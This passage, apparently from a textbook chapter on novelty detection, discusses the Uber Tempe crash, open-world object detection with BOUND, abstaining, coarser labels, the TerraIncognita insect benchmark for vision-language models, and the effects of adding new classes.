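"Pedestrian" was one of the software's known classes, so the crash is not an example of an input from a new class. But she was in an unusual situation, away from a crosswalk and beside a bicycle. Press accounts, including IEEE Spectrum's, reported that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's final report states more narrowly that the software assigned such pedestrians no explicit goal, but might still predict that they would cross if it classified them as pedestrians continuously.

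The fear of false alarms also played a part. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits. Its design did not allow emergency braking just to make a collision less severe.

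At those limits, a stop from 44 miles per hour takes about 3.5 seconds, so a correct prediction soon after the first detection would have left enough time. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019), but this is Uber's own assessment of a single case it already knew about.

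Much of the failure was unrelated to classification. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road and intervene, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, without fully replacing them. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, rarely checked what they were doing, and had what the NTSB called an inadequate safety culture. A better novelty detector would have removed one of several causes, and only if the software had then slowed the car for an unknown object.

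### Objects that a detector does not find

The car's sensors detected the woman, but an image-based object detector can miss an unknown object entirely. The system then never computes a novelty score for it.

In *open-world object detection*, a program must find objects, name those of known classes, and label the rest "unknown". Zhang, Lu and Betz (2025) present one such detector, BOUND, in *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection*. They trained it on everyday photographs in which only some of 80 classes had labels, then counted how many objects of the remaining classes it reported as unknown.

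BOUND found between 21% and 28% of these unknown objects, depending on the classes it had learned. Most of the earlier detectors that Zhang and colleagues compared it with found fewer, and some found under 5%. There was also some conflict between detecting known classes and finding unknown objects. RandBox was better on the first set of known classes, but found 10.6% of the unknown objects where BOUND found 20.9%. Zhang and colleagues report no precision for the unknown label, so the results don't show how many of the "unknown" boxes contained nothing of interest.

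They trace the missed objects to the detector learning what an object is mainly from known classes, which makes it more likely to find unknown objects that resemble those classes. Those with a distinct appearance "often go unnoticed". Usually, distinct objects are the easier ones to handle. A classifier trained on horses and dogs can reject a picture of a chair more easily than a picture of a zebra, whereas a detector trained on the same classes may well draw a box around the zebra, though it may label it a horse, and miss the chair.

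This is a serious weakness in a car, since fallen cargo can look unlike anything in the training data. But the results come from a camera-only detector tested on photographs of everyday scenes. A car that also measures distances with radar or lasers, as the one in Tempe did, can detect an object without recognising it.

### Responses to a flagged input

The simplest response to an input flagged as new is to *abstain* and return no class name. How safe this is depends on what happens without an answer. A photo album can leave a picture unlabelled, but a self-driving car must still steer and brake when its classifier abstains on an object ahead.

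A second response is to send the input to a person. This suits moth surveys, where a taxonomist can examine a picture weeks later, but not decisions that must be made within a second. Reviewers who see only flagged pictures also never learn about the zebras that the classifier confidently called horses. To estimate how many inputs from new classes the classifier accepts, they need to check a random sample of the accepted pictures too.

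AI safety researchers want such warnings for similar reasons. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists anomaly detection as part of monitoring, since operators need to know when a system encounters unfamiliar conditions or someone misuses it in a new way.

The system can also give a *coarser label*, such as "unknown animal". Zhang and colleagues point out that a car should wait for an unknown animal, which may move, and drive around unknown debris. If the label is only "unknown", the car can't tell which to do. BOUND therefore arranges its classes in a tree and can give an unknown object a label from a higher level.

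How well this works depends on the tree and on the known classes. On a dataset of about 1,200 classes, a third of them unknown, BOUND assigned 79.5% of the unknown objects it found to the right group when the tree had three levels, and 38.1% when it had five. It found only about a quarter of the unknown objects, so with three levels it found and correctly grouped about 21% of all unknown objects. In a test where the known classes all came from a few groups, the share grouped correctly fell to 5% or less, because a detector trained only on animals, for example, has not learned a food group for an unknown fruit.

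Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) also found coarser labels more reliable in *TerraIncognita*, which tested twelve vision-language models on insects. They used 200 pictures of 100 well-documented species and 237 pictures of 100 rare ones, mostly from field trips in Central and South America. The models had to give each insect's order, family, genus and species, and answer "Unknown" at any level where they were unsure.

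On the well-documented insects, GPT-4.1 and o3 both reached an F-measure of 100% when identifying the order, such as beetles or moths, so a system that stopped at the order would have been right almost every time. Their F-measures fell to about 44% for the family, 8% and 14% respectively for the genus, and under 2% for the species.

The models were poor at deciding when to name a species. The table shows how often selected models gave a species name for a well-documented insect and how often they handled a rare one correctly, usually by abstaining. This part of the test counts any species name for a well-documented insect as correct, even if it is the wrong name.

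| Model | Gave a species, well-documented insects (%) | Correct on rare insects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.0 | 55.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0 | 58.7 |
| o3 | 31.5 | 80.2 |
| Grok-2 Vision | 1.0 | 87.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0 | 87.8 |

The two models at the bottom of the table did best on rare insects because they almost never named a species for any insect. A program would probably also get their shared score of 87.8% by always answering "Unknown", since twelve of the rare species do have a species label. Gemini 2.5 Flash named a species for 40% of the well-documented insects and got about 41% of the rare ones wrong, so whether it abstained seems to have had little to do with rarity. Of the models in the table, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet separated the two groups best, but far from reliably. GPT-4.1 named a species for 61% of the well-documented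 insects and got about 45% of the rare ones wrong.

All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so these figures do not describe current systems. A high rate of abstaining on inputs from new classes still means little unless the model also answers on inputs from known ones.

Chiranjeevi and colleagues also had an entomologist examine the models' explanations. Some cited body parts not visible in the picture, and others relied on the insect's behaviour or life cycle, which nobody can infer from a photograph. Anyone reviewing flagged inputs should therefore look at the picture before reading the model's explanation.

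### Grouping and adding new classes

If many flagged pictures show zebras, the engineer will want to add "zebra" to the classifier. Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open World Recognition* (2015) describes a system that keeps adding classes this way for as long as it is in use. An *open-world recognition* system detects inputs from unknown classes, people label them, and the system learns the new classes in addition to the old ones.

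A program can reduce the labelling work by grouping similar pictures first, so that a person names each group once. *Generalised category discovery* means sorting unlabelled pictures into known classes and newly found groups, usually with the help of labelled pictures of the known classes. It works best for new classes with many pictures. When Qin and colleagues grouped pictures to make up for missing class names, they discarded very small groups because these may be noise, a rule that would also discard rare species. The 197 pictures from Barro Colorado Island show 133 new species, about 1.5 pictures each, so a program has almost nothing to group and a taxonomist has to examine the pictures one by one.

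Adding classes also affects the ones the system already knows. Zhang and colleagues trained BOUND on the 80 classes in four stages and tested it after each stage on all the classes it had learned so far. They divided the classes in two ways, one that spreads similar classes across the stages and one that keeps them together. They measured performance on known classes by *mean average precision*, which is higher when a detector finds objects and names them correctly.

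| Stage | Spread: known classes (%) | Spread: unknown objects found (%) | Together: known classes (%) | Together: unknown objects found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9 | 20.9 | 72.7 | 22.6 |
| 2 | 44.1 | 20.6 | 52.0 | 24.8 |
| 3 | 36.8 | 22.0 | 45.8 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 32.7 | – | 44.4 | – |

In both cases, the result for known classes fell by well over a third between the first stage and the last. Forgetting is probably part of the cause, since training on new classes changes what a network has learned about old ones. BOUND retrains on stored examples of earlier classes to limit this. But adding classes also gives the detector more possible wrong answers, and the later classes may be harder. A detector trained on all 80 classes at once would show how much of the loss comes from learning in stages.

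The share of unknown objects that BOUND found stayed about the same or rose slightly, but its alarms could still have become less reliable, because each added class makes new inputs rarer. Suppose 60 of the 100 new pictures from the camera at the start show zebras, and the engineer adds "zebra" to the classifier, which leaves only 40 new pictures among the 10,000. If the detector still flags 5% of known pictures and catches half of the new ones, it raises 498 false alarms and 20 correct ones. The share of correct alarms falls from 9% to 4%, so the engineer needs to set the threshold again.
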